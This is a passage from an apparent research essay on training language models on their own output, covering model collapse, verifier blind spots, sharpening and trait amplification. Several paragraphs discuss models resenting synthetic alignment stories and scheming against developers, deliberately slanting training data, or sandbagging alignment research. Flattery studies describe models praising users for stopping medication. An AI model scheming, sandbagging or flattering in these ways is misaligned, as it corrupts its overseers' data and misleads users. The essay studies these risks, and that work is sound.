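In a familiar kind of story, parents raise a child with a false and sheltered picture of the world, and the child turns against them when it finds out. *The Matrix* has a similar plot. A model that identified with the rebellious child would distrust its makers and might scheme against them.

One reader replied that there is no evidence for this, and thought a model trained without such stories is more likely to resent its later training than a model trained on them is to resent the stories. The reader also cited Slocum and colleagues, who found that a document's stated reliability made little difference to whether a model believed its content. The author answered that the same study found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world, and that more capable models might come to store alignment documents in the same way. The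 study also used about 20 million tokens, whereas alignment pretraining uses billions.

Another reader argued that a model could be put off by the documents only if it understood its situation while reading them or recalled them in detail much later. By then it would have read many kinds of synthetic text and would have little reason to single out the stories about AI. The author agreed that one of these conditions must hold, but still expected a model to care more about text that claims to describe the world than about exercises meant to build its skills.

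Both sides support telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, which is an easy precaution. The author would go further and use only honest datasets, such as Claude's constitution, which sets out principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world. The example is imperfect, because Anthropic also turns the constitution into invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. Minder and colleagues come closer to what the author wants by leaving real documents in place and inserting comments that openly give an assistant's view of them. Developers could also repeat real documents that encourage cooperation, but the author and the second reader suspect that too few exist.

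This is the least supported of the sceptics' arguments. It requires a model to recognise the stories as invented and also take them as a betrayal, and people rarely resent a fable they know is a fable. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* admits that the evidence is weak, but fairly points out that if early documents shape a model's character so deeply that later training can't easily change it, a bad outcome would be as hard to change as a good one.

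### Which claims researchers can test now

Much of this can be tested on current models. Researchers can count the faults in each round, and they already study drifting traits and model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output produce less varied output. They can plant a regular error in a dataset and see whether the student learns it, or give a teacher a known preference and look for it in the student. They can also tell one student that its stories are synthetic and leave another to work it out.

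Researchers can study deliberate influence by instructing a model to slant a dataset, as a stand-in for a model that would do so without being told. In June 2026, Anthropic described a framework that uses this kind of adversarial testing to judge whether training can counter scheming models, such as those that do alignment research badly on purpose.

The other claims concern systems that are stronger than their overseers. An experimenter can count planted errors only by knowing the right answers. If the teacher, the checker and everyone on the project share a mistaken idea of what makes an economic policy good, no score will reveal it. Getting a current model to slant data on instruction doesn't show what a model could do if it understood training better than its developers. Similarly, a current model's calm acceptance of synthetic stories is weak evidence of how a model would react if it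 could recall and analyse everything it had read. Researchers can imitate the situation by giving a checker less information than they have and seeing what it misses. But they choose the size of that gap, and with a stronger system they wouldn't know how large it was.

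## Can a model's own output teach it anything new?

If a developer has a model answer 100,000 questions and then trains it on every answer, unchanged, the model learns nothing on average. Suppose it answers a question with "11:15" 60% of the time and "12:15" the other 40%. Repeated samples will contain the two answers in about those proportions, and the weights that best fit those samples are the ones the model already has.

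The training objective shows why. Write p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply y to prompt x. Training on a reply moves the weights in the direction that makes it more likely, written ∇ log p_θ(y | x). When the replies come from the model itself, the average push is

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇ p_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the updates from different replies cancel out on average. A particular sample will still move the weights a little, because by chance it contains too many of some replies, but this movement doesn't tend to improve the model.

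Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect the puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. They explain that self-training can still work because models contain knowledge that is hard to get out. Someone who can multiply already has all the information needed to find 347 × 862, but still has to work out the answer. After that, they can memorise 299,114 and give it immediately.

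### What can make the data better

Extra computation can improve a dataset without adding any information. For example, a model can correct arrival times it got wrong in a quick answer by checking them with arithmetic it can already do. But more computation won't reveal which platform tomorrow's 9:40 train leaves from if nothing in the model's training data settles the question.

Other sources can supply information the model lacks. A checker may have the right answers or run the model's code, and a person may know that a proposed treatment is dangerous. A written principle can state what the developers want, which the model might not have guessed. New observations, such as today's timetable or the result of an experiment, can correct all of these sources.

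With a checker, a model can even find things that nobody knew. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Clark describes, a language model writes programs, a second program scores them, and the best ones go back into the model's prompt. The system found new and improved solutions to problems in mathematics and computer science. It relied on scoring every candidate automatically, much as AlphaZero relies on the rules of a game.

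### What a majority vote adds

A majority vote has no outside standard, so it strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority of five independent attempts is right with probability

0.6⁵ + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 10(0.6³)(0.4²) ≈ 0.68

If the model answers a question correctly only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. On a test split evenly between such questions and ones the model answers correctly 60% of the time, voting would make the answers more consistent but leave accuracy at 50%. Voting raises overall accuracy only if the model favours the right answer on enough of the questions.

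*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of voting for written reasoning and suggested using the voted answers as training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model answered each training question 32 times, and they finetuned it on all the reasoning that led to the most common answer, without checking whether that answer was correct.

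In one example, the model has to calculate the cost of a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two of the three attempts shown get $108, while the third leaves out the appetiser and gets $96. The majority vote keeps the two that agree.

On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% before finetuning, and accuracy with voting rose to 82.1% afterwards. Learning only to reproduce the vote wouldn't explain the second gain, since making a winning answer more likely doesn't change which answer wins. The model had probably learned something from the training questions that helped with different ones. Wrong majorities were a smaller problem than one might expect, because they usually had fewer attempts behind them and so contributed less to the dataset.

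### When checking is easier than producing

A model can do better than count its answers if it can recognise the good ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap:

gap = (average score of the outputs, weighted by the model's own verdicts) − (average score of all its outputs)

With a simple filter, the weighted average is the average score of the outputs the model accepts. The gap between this and the average score of all its outputs depends on whether the model accepts good answers more often than bad ones. If it rejects both equally often, filtering doesn't raise the average, even if the model is very strict.

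In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to logic puzzles. It accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the incorrect ones. On puzzles that the model solves 62% of the time, keeping the solutions it accepts would produce a dataset that is only 67% correct. After one round of training on its own judgments, the model accepted 31 correct solutions and only 9 incorrect ones, which would raise that figure to 85%.

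Checking a solution is easier than producing one when the solution is hard to find but its parts can be tested. A filled-in sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Language models have a similar asymmetry. Huang, Block and colleagues show that finding a model's most likely reply can be intractable, while computing the probability of a given reply is easy.

For facts, the advantage exists because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name it. When the researchers trained them on a different cure, the models named the new one but accepted both as correct. A model that does this would let outdated answers into its own training data.

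Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve themselves on information retrieval. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' result, because recognition has an advantage only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall. The smallest models also failed to improve themselves on mathematics, though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap grew with pretraining compute when measured relative to the room left for improvement. But it fell to zero within a handful of rounds, and the outputs became less varied.

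Some answers are as hard to judge as to produce. Judging whether an economic policy will work, for example, takes about as much understanding of the economy as designing the policy. A model may also need separate training to check answers. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to solve problems didn't improve its checking, but training it to check improved its solutions. Qi and colleagues' model did become a better checker after a round of self-training, so the first finding may not hold for every task or method.

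### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues use "sharpening" for any training that shifts a model towards the replies it rates most highly itself. In one version, the ideal result is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) / β)

Here r is the model's own rating of a reply, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If r is the logarithm of the reply's old probability and β is 1, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two replies with probabilities of 60% and 40% then move to 69% and 31%, which is close to the result of a majority vote over five sampled replies.

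Sharpening makes a model's best existing answers more likely, but it can't supply one that the model would never have given. It multiplies each reply's old probability by other factors, so a reply that began at zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a proof that would appear once in a trillion attempts is too rare to find in practice.

### One attempt and many attempts

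To tell sharpening from new ability, researchers compare a model's success on one attempt with its success within many. They call these pass@1 and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a model solves each of 75 problems in 40% of its attempts and never solves the other 25. Its one-attempt score is 30%, and its 32-attempt score is 75%. Training could raise the one-attempt score to 45% by making the model solve the same 75 problems 60% of the time, which would leave the 32-attempt score at 75%. Training could instead teach the model to solve the other 25 problems 60% of the time, which would also raise the one-attempt score to 45% but would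 raise the 32-attempt score to almost 100%.

Qi and colleagues made this comparison on puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model had to work out from their statements who was who. In each round, Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to every puzzle and judged each of them 16 times. Training then made the accepted solutions more likely than the rejected ones. The model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but the test had up to eight:

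| Self-checked training | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 78.0% |
| One round | 40.7% | 77.4% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% |

The one-attempt score rose by 13 points and the 32-attempt score by less than one, as expected from sharpening. A mathematics test showed the same pattern with smaller gains. One round of training on verdicts from the true answers gave a one-attempt score of 46.6% on the puzzles, higher than three rounds of training on the model's own verdicts. The gap was much smaller for the larger Gemma 3 12B, which reached 52.8% after training on solutions it had revised using its own criticism, compared with 53.6% after training with the true answers.

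An outside checker doesn't guarantee that a model learns a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

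### When training extends what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning, like filtering, teaches a model nothing from problems it never solves, although *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs to learn from these problems. A curriculum that leads up to them through easier problems could help. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the model writes easier, related versions of the problems it hasn't solved. The compiler for Lean, a language for formal proofs, checks the model's answers, so the model doesn't grade them itself.

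*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports one of the larger gains from a strict outside check, which accepted only programs that launched cleanly. Over three rounds, the success rate per attempt on 25 unfamiliar tasks rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, and the share of tasks solved within 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. The original model had a small chance of solving even the four tasks it had failed, though it needed about 25 to 35 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. The rise to 100% therefore looks like new ability at 32 attempts, but would look more like sharpening if the models were given more attempts.

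*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why studies disagree. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved success within 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Studies on standard mathematics and programming tests often find only sharpening because pretraining has covered those subjects heavily.

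Whether a gain counts as sharpening or new ability also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has four steps, and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 600 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it completes the task 41% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it now often completes a task that it would usually have failed in 64 attempts. Several rounds of training can therefore in principle go further than one, provided that each round leaves the model able to attempt something harder. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on small puzzles roughly doubled one-attempt success on puzzles with six to eight people, from 10.3% to 19.7%. But the 32-attempt scores stayed flat, so this was not enough to extend the range of puzzles the model could solve.

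### Unchecked data that helped

One result seems to contradict the argument that unchecked output teaches a model nothing. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without testing whether they worked. One 30-billion-parameter model's score with a single attempt per problem rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On hard problems, its success rate within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

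But Zhang and colleagues changed how these samples were generated. They adjusted the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and removed the least likely tokens at each step. They argue that this helps because some points in code allow several reasonable continuations, while others allow only one. When a program needs a particular variable name, the wrong one can break it, so even a small chance of error matters. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being a fatal error, a 500-token program has a 37% chance of containing none. Halving the error rate raises that chance to 61%.

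Removing unlikely tokens is a crude check based on the model's own probabilities. Without training, adjusting the temperature never got the model above 43.5%, so the training did something that changing the temperature could not. The improvement within five attempts shows that the model's answers didn't all become alike. It doesn't show that the model gained a new ability, since the original model might have found the same solutions in 500 attempts.

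Training on unchecked data can also make a model worse. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on its own unfiltered code, and its scores fell. The model improved when it first filtered its solutions using three kinds of check. In one, the model guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. Checks were repeated, and a solution entered the dataset only if it passed every time.

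On a difficult mathematics competition, this method raised the one-attempt score from 59.3% to 69.3%, while filtering with a simple question about correctness gave 64.7%. Running the full checks at test time instead gave 68.0% but could take 168 model calls per problem. Lee and Liang warn that such training can still reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. They used different sampling settings and model versions from Zhang and colleagues, so it isn't clear why unfiltered code helped in one study and hurt in the other.

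The value of checking also varies with the task. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports that training an image model on its own corrected prompts raised its score from 13.45 to 37.94 without checking the corrected images, and to 39.37 with checking. Most of the gain evidently came from the extra work of correction, though this was a single run.

### Judgement without an answer key

No program can check whether advice to a grieving friend was wise. Davidson and colleagues put judgements of beauty and literary quality in a separate "aesthetic" class of generation-verification gap because they are hard to measure objectively. They note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. A model that can recognise better work could learn from its own drafts. But it may prefer a letter because it is kinder or merely because it is longer, and its own scores for kindness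 wouldn't show which.

Results on open-ended questions give another reason for caution. When Qi and colleagues trained the same small model on a varied set of reasoning questions, including proofs and scientific questions that can't be checked automatically, it gained only 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. They suspect that the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though the different mix of questions may also explain the result. Moral and personal advice is even harder to check.

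The signal for improving a model's values therefore has to come from a person, a text or the model's own considered view. A text can work well. In Anthropic's project on difficult advice, almost all of the benefit depended on rewriting the replies with the constitution as a reference. The constitution described what the developers wanted, so the experiment doesn't show what the model could have reached by reflection alone.

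Suppose a manager asks a model whether to warn her team about layoffs that may not happen. In 60% of its quick replies, the model advises her to wait, and in the other 40% it advises her to tell them now. Voting would make it recommend waiting more consistently, with no reason to think that waiting is better. Now suppose the model thinks for longer, takes into account that one employee has told the manager he is about to sign a mortgage, and advises her to tell the team now.

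The longer reply could be an improvement, because it uses a relevant fact that the quick ones ignored. It could also be one of the model's existing opinions with a better argument. Cases where reflection reverses the usual quick answer are the most useful for distinguishing these two possibilities, since voting among quick answers can't reliably produce them. A developer could show both replies to experienced managers without revealing which came from longer thought, then see which they prefer and whether the reasons are sound.

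Another test would start from models with different faults, such as one that flatters and one that is needlessly harsh. If each model just repeats its original advice more confidently after reflection, reflection is only restating its existing bias. If both move towards advice that outside judges consider better, reflection is probably correcting something. Agreement between the models would not be enough to show this, because they may have learned the same prejudice in pretraining.

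Some advice also has consequences that people can observe. The developer could ask the managers and their teams six months later how the decision turned out. Such evidence is slow and noisy, but it comes from outside both the model and the judges. It would be especially valuable if the model's view were better than the judges' own, because they might reject that view at first. The model's explanation could convince them, but a persuasive model could also convince them of a bad view, so the judges should hear the best case against it too.

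## Do faults grow over repeated rounds?

A small fault in a dataset may do little harm if the developer trains one student on it and stops, but it could do much more harm if that student writes the next dataset. The models may lose variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse, or a trait such as flattery may get stronger in every round. The loop may also reach a stable point, where further rounds change very little. Developers have to measure variety and traits separately, because a model can lose much of its variety while flattering people as often as before.

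### How repeated sampling loses variety

When a model trains on its own unchanged output, random sampling errors have little effect in one round but accumulate over many. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls, the new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls.

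This outcome isn't unusual. Ten rolls have a 16% chance of containing no 2, since (5/6)^10 is about 0.16, and the same goes for each of the other numbers. The first round therefore removes about one number on average. If each round uses n rolls, the average chance that two rolls of the die after t rounds will differ is

(5/6) × (1 − 1/n)^t

With ten rolls per round, this falls from 83% to 29% after ten rounds and to 10% after twenty. Eventually only one number is left, a state that *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

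Variety is lost much more slowly with larger samples. With 100,000 rolls per round, the die would lose almost no variety over twenty rounds. But a reply that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of being absent from a dataset of that size. Rare cases therefore disappear first, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on them deteriorates early.

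*RAG Collapse* points out that, apart from chance, a model may fail to match its training data because the model is too small or because training didn't find the best weights. A bigger sample doesn't fix errors from either of these causes.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early result. Language models trained repeatedly on their own output concentrated their probabilities on fewer and fewer continuations, and eventually wrote text that no longer resembled the original data. In the basic version of this loop, each model's output replaces the earlier data.

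The result changes if the developer keeps the old data. Suppose the person with the die keeps a record of every roll and adds ten new ones in each round. A number that has come up once can no longer disappear. The accidents also matter less over time, because the new rolls make up half of the record in the second round, a third in the next, and so on. Measured as variance, the total random error is on average no more than

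1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error from the first ten rolls alone. When new rolls replace the old ones, there is no such shrinking, and the errors accumulate until only one number remains.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in trained models, which no longer collapsed when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the synthetic data can pile up until the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. One alternative is to keep the real data and add only the latest model's output. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays collapse, and that mixing in real data doesn't always prevent it.

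Part of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* warns that researchers use the term in different ways. A model whose performance levels off slightly below that of a model trained on human text might count as collapsed under one definition and stable under another.

These experiments were mostly about a future in which developers unknowingly train on an internet full of model-written text. A developer who generates a dataset on purpose is in a better position because they know which texts are synthetic, can keep the original data, and can correct or reject bad outputs before training on them.

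### How much outside correction is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, worked out how much correction a loop needs to keep improving. In their procedure, the model tries every question several times, and a checker keeps a correct answer if it finds one. If it finds none, the question goes to an outside source, such as a group of people, whose answers enter the dataset unchecked. A new model then trains on everything collected so far.

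The outside source can be very poor. It has to answer some fixed share β of the questions correctly, but it doesn't need to know which answers are right, and it may succeed only on the easiest ones. Amin and colleagues prove that the share of wrong answers will very probably fall to ε or less after T rounds if the model gets enough attempts at each question and

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

Here α is the total weight of the outside answers in each round's data. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, the outside source gets 10% right, and the developer wants at most 5% wrong answers. If α is 0.05, then 58 rounds are enough, each with about 150 attempts per question.

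The proof works because the checker adds copies of right answers to the dataset, but not of wrong ones. In each round, the source correctly answers at least a tenth of the questions it receives. A model trained on those correct answers will sometimes repeat them, and with enough attempts the checker will find one and add another copy. If the source were always wrong and the model began by getting every question wrong, the checker would never find a right answer.

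This result is less surprising because it assumes that the student reproduces the proportions in its data exactly, even for very rare examples, and that the checker never makes a mistake. Amin and colleagues describe the amount of correction they need as nearly minimal, which is fair if we count only the outside answers. But a checker that never errs also keeps supplying a lot of outside information, and nobody has such a checker for many of the tasks that interest Christiano.

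They also tried the procedure on school mathematics problems with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The loops below all ran for five rounds:

| Training data | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% |
| The model's own solutions, unchecked | 15.3% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 37.1% |
| Correct solutions plus outside solutions to failed problems | 44.6% |
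| The same, with half of the outside solutions wrong | 43.8% |

Unchecked training made the model worse, while the checked loops did at least as well as training on human-written solutions. The wrong outside solutions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the "outside" source was the original Gemma model with extra attempts at the hard problems. The answer key showed which of its solutions were correct, so most of the new information came from the key. On a programming task with only 374 training problems, the outside solutions made little difference to accuracy on new problems.

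A checker that measures the wrong thing gives much less protection. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small code models on their own programs for five rounds. Some versions filtered the programs by fixed rules, such as accepting only those that compiled, and others by the model's own ratings. None of the checks tested whether a program solved its problem, and every version ended below its starting score. On a programming test, one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 37.2% to 4.3% with no check, to 9.8% with the compiling check, and to 12.2% with its own ratings.

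The compiling check did improve what it measured. In the last round, 89.8% of the programs it accepted ran, compared with 33.4% without a check. The self-ratings failed differently, with the model rating its programs more and more highly while fewer of them were correct. Once a model rates everything it writes equally highly, its ratings can't be used to filter out bad programs.

Song, Cai and Zhao conclude that a stable loop needs verification from outside the model. That is probably right, but their results support it only weakly, because self-ratings gave the best final score on the main test for three of the four models. The experiment shows more clearly that a loop can fail under either kind of check when nobody tests for correctness.

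### A checker with a blind spot

Most real checkers test roughly the right thing and make some mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model starts out 30% correct. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 270 of the 300 correct ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are correct. If the student copies the accepted data exactly, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The student is about 90% correct after the second round and about 97.5% after the third.

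In this calculation, the checker's mistakes are random, so a wrong answer that gets through once will probably be caught the next time. If the checker instead always accepts the same fifth of wrong answers, perhaps because they sound confident, the first dataset is still 66% correct. But the checker can't catch any of the 140 wrong answers in it, so the student trained on them makes only mistakes of this kind. In the second round, the checker accepts all of those mistakes while still rejecting a tenth of the correct answers. The correct share falls to 63% and continues to fall in later rounds.

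A third checker makes many more mistakes, accepting 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, but makes them at random:

| Checker's mistakes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, random | 66% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Few, but always the same wrong answers accepted | 66% | 63% | 61% | 43% |
| Many, random | 39% | 49% | 59% | 96% |

After ten rounds, the checker that makes frequent random mistakes has produced a far better model than the one that makes fewer but systematic mistakes. Random mistakes, even frequent ones, slow improvement without compounding, while systematic ones limit how much the model can improve and can then reverse some of its gains.

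In practice, a checker's mistakes are rarely random. A program gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, and a model used as a judge tends to favor the same kinds of answers in every round. Running such a checker again won't reveal the errors it misses. A developer could change checkers between rounds, or have people examine a sample of the accepted answers for mistakes that keep getting through.

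The same arithmetic applies to traits. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of flattering replies and 50% of plain ones. The developer might not notice this slight preference in one dataset, but it multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain replies by 1.2 each round. A model that flatters in 10% of its replies would flatter in 41% of them after ten rounds.

### When copying strengthens a bias

A bias can grow even without a judge. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of photographs of women working in healthcare. People have tagged two thirds of them "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which is right. A model that always gives the more likely tag will tag every new picture "nurse". If the developer adds as many of these newly tagged pictures to the set as it first held, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

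A model that chooses tags at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would tag two thirds of the new pictures as nurses and leave the share unchanged. But preserving the share would lower accuracy to 56%, compared with 67% for the model that always chooses "nurse".

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow when people keep adding data. Let m be the number of examples that people label in each round, k the number that the model labels, and δ the most by which a model's bias can differ from its training data's, a gap that must not widen as the dataset grows. Then the bias can never move further from the original human data than

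((m + k)/m) × δ

The limit is 5δ if models label 80% of the new examples and 2δ if they label half. Without any new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

In their experiments, the outcome depended heavily on δ. One image classifier closely matched the balance of its training data, in which half the images showed dogs. The share of images it labelled as dogs grew by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though models labelled 80% of the new images. Its overall accuracy improved over those rounds because the dataset was growing.

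Another model described what people in photographs were doing. For activities usually associated with women in the dataset, people had labelled 70% of the subjects female, but the first model labelled 90% of them female. This gap makes δ 20 points, which is too large for the formula to give a useful limit. The share labelled female reached 97% within 16 rounds, and 95% even when people labelled half of the new images. For activities associated with men, the share labelled male rose.

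Taori and Hashimoto also compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, an early language model. They used the average number of quotation marks in an output as a sign of repetitive text. With random sampling, this average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, but with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Drift can also reduce a fault. The share of toxic outputs under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%.

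This is a problem for anyone using amplification, because it is meant to produce data that differ from the model's ordinary output. On a disputed political question, for example, a majority vote of 11 attempts would turn a 60% lean to one side into a 75% lean, just as it raises accuracy in arithmetic. A developer can avoid some of this by using majority votes only for questions that have a right answer, and sampling ordinary replies to the rest.

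### Seven traits over repeated rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested directly whether seven traits grow when models train on their predecessors' output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The traits were flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, a mystical and gushing tone, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA shares.

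Roe and colleagues first finetuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. In one example of flattery, a user planned to replace all their books with rocks, and the reply called it a genius move. The finetuned model then replied to ordinary requests for advice, and the researchers trained the next model on those replies. In the main chat and document experiments, every round restarted from the initial model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the data. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

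They used three training methods, and varied whether each round restarted or carried on from the previous weights:

| Training method | Weights at the start of each round | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat replies | Initial model | Traits held steady or faded |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | 12 of 270 trials showed amplification |
| Imitating documents | Carried over | No clear amplification, in one model |
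| Preferring newer replies to older ones | Carried over | Amplification was common |
| Preferring newer replies to older ones | Initial model | Traits mostly held steady |

Traits rarely grew over repeated rounds of chat training, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the trait and 30 or 40 replies in each later round. With 26 initial examples, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 replies per round, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and in other runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

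Roe and colleagues then repeated the cases in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first trained model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew again in only one of 170. The second figure probably understates how often traits grow, because many of the retrained models barely showed the trait at the start. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 could change the trait from almost absent to strong.

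The document experiments used four models and three of the traits. Amplification again depended on the amount of data. In the clearest cases, a trait grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. Amplification reappeared under some other training settings, so it depended somewhat less on the exact setup than it did in chats.

When a trait grew under either kind of imitation, the model usually became less coherent. The most superstitiously optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since people would notice that such a model was broken. Flattery was an exception, because some models that became more flattering still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

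Preference training gave the most worrying results. The researchers used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies by lowering this loss:

−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π gives the new model's probabilities. The probabilities from the model at the start of the round are π_ref, β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to that starting model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best.

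Imitation stops changing a student once it matches its teacher, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, so training keeps pushing the model in the same direction. If the weights carry over between rounds, π_ref also moves forward each time, and each round continues from where the last one ended. Under this procedure, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice grew only slightly. The models mostly stayed coherent, although in some runs their sentences became very short.

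Restarting from the initial model in every round mostly stopped the trait from growing. In the one exception, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never declined, the trait stopped growing after the second round. This suggests that developers who repeatedly update a model on users' preferences could take the simple precaution of keeping the new data but returning to an earlier checkpoint before training on them.

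The study's scale limits what it can show about large developers' models. Most rounds used tens or hundreds of examples, every conversation had a single turn, and the researchers measured each trait with 12 questions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained only a small set of added weights in each model. They also left out most of what developers do to improve a dataset. No judge chose among the replies in the imitation experiments, so the results can't show what would happen if a judge slightly preferred flattery. In that case restarting might help less, because the judge's preference would build up in the data as well as in the weights.

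### Where a chain of learners settles

Research on how languages change helps explain why most traits held steady or faded. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies iterated learning theory, which studies chains where each learner's output becomes the next learner's data. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges to their shared prior, which is what they considered likely before seeing any data. In a related experiment, each person learned the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The answers soon settled on a rising straight line, whatever the first person had seen.

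Write h for what a learner might conclude, such as "be frank" or "flatter", and d for the data it sees. If teachers hold each h as often as the prior P(h) implies, then their students will too:

Σ_d P(h′ | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

Repeated rounds therefore move learners towards their prior and keep them there. Suppose each learner starts with a prior of 20% for frankness and 80% for flattery. It sees one reply from its teacher, updates these probabilities, and picks one of the two at random using the updated probabilities. A frank teacher gives a frank reply 90% of the time, and a flattering teacher does so 10% of the time. If the first teacher is frank, the chance that the learner is frank is 63% after one round, 43% after two and 32% after three, and it keeps falling towards 20%.

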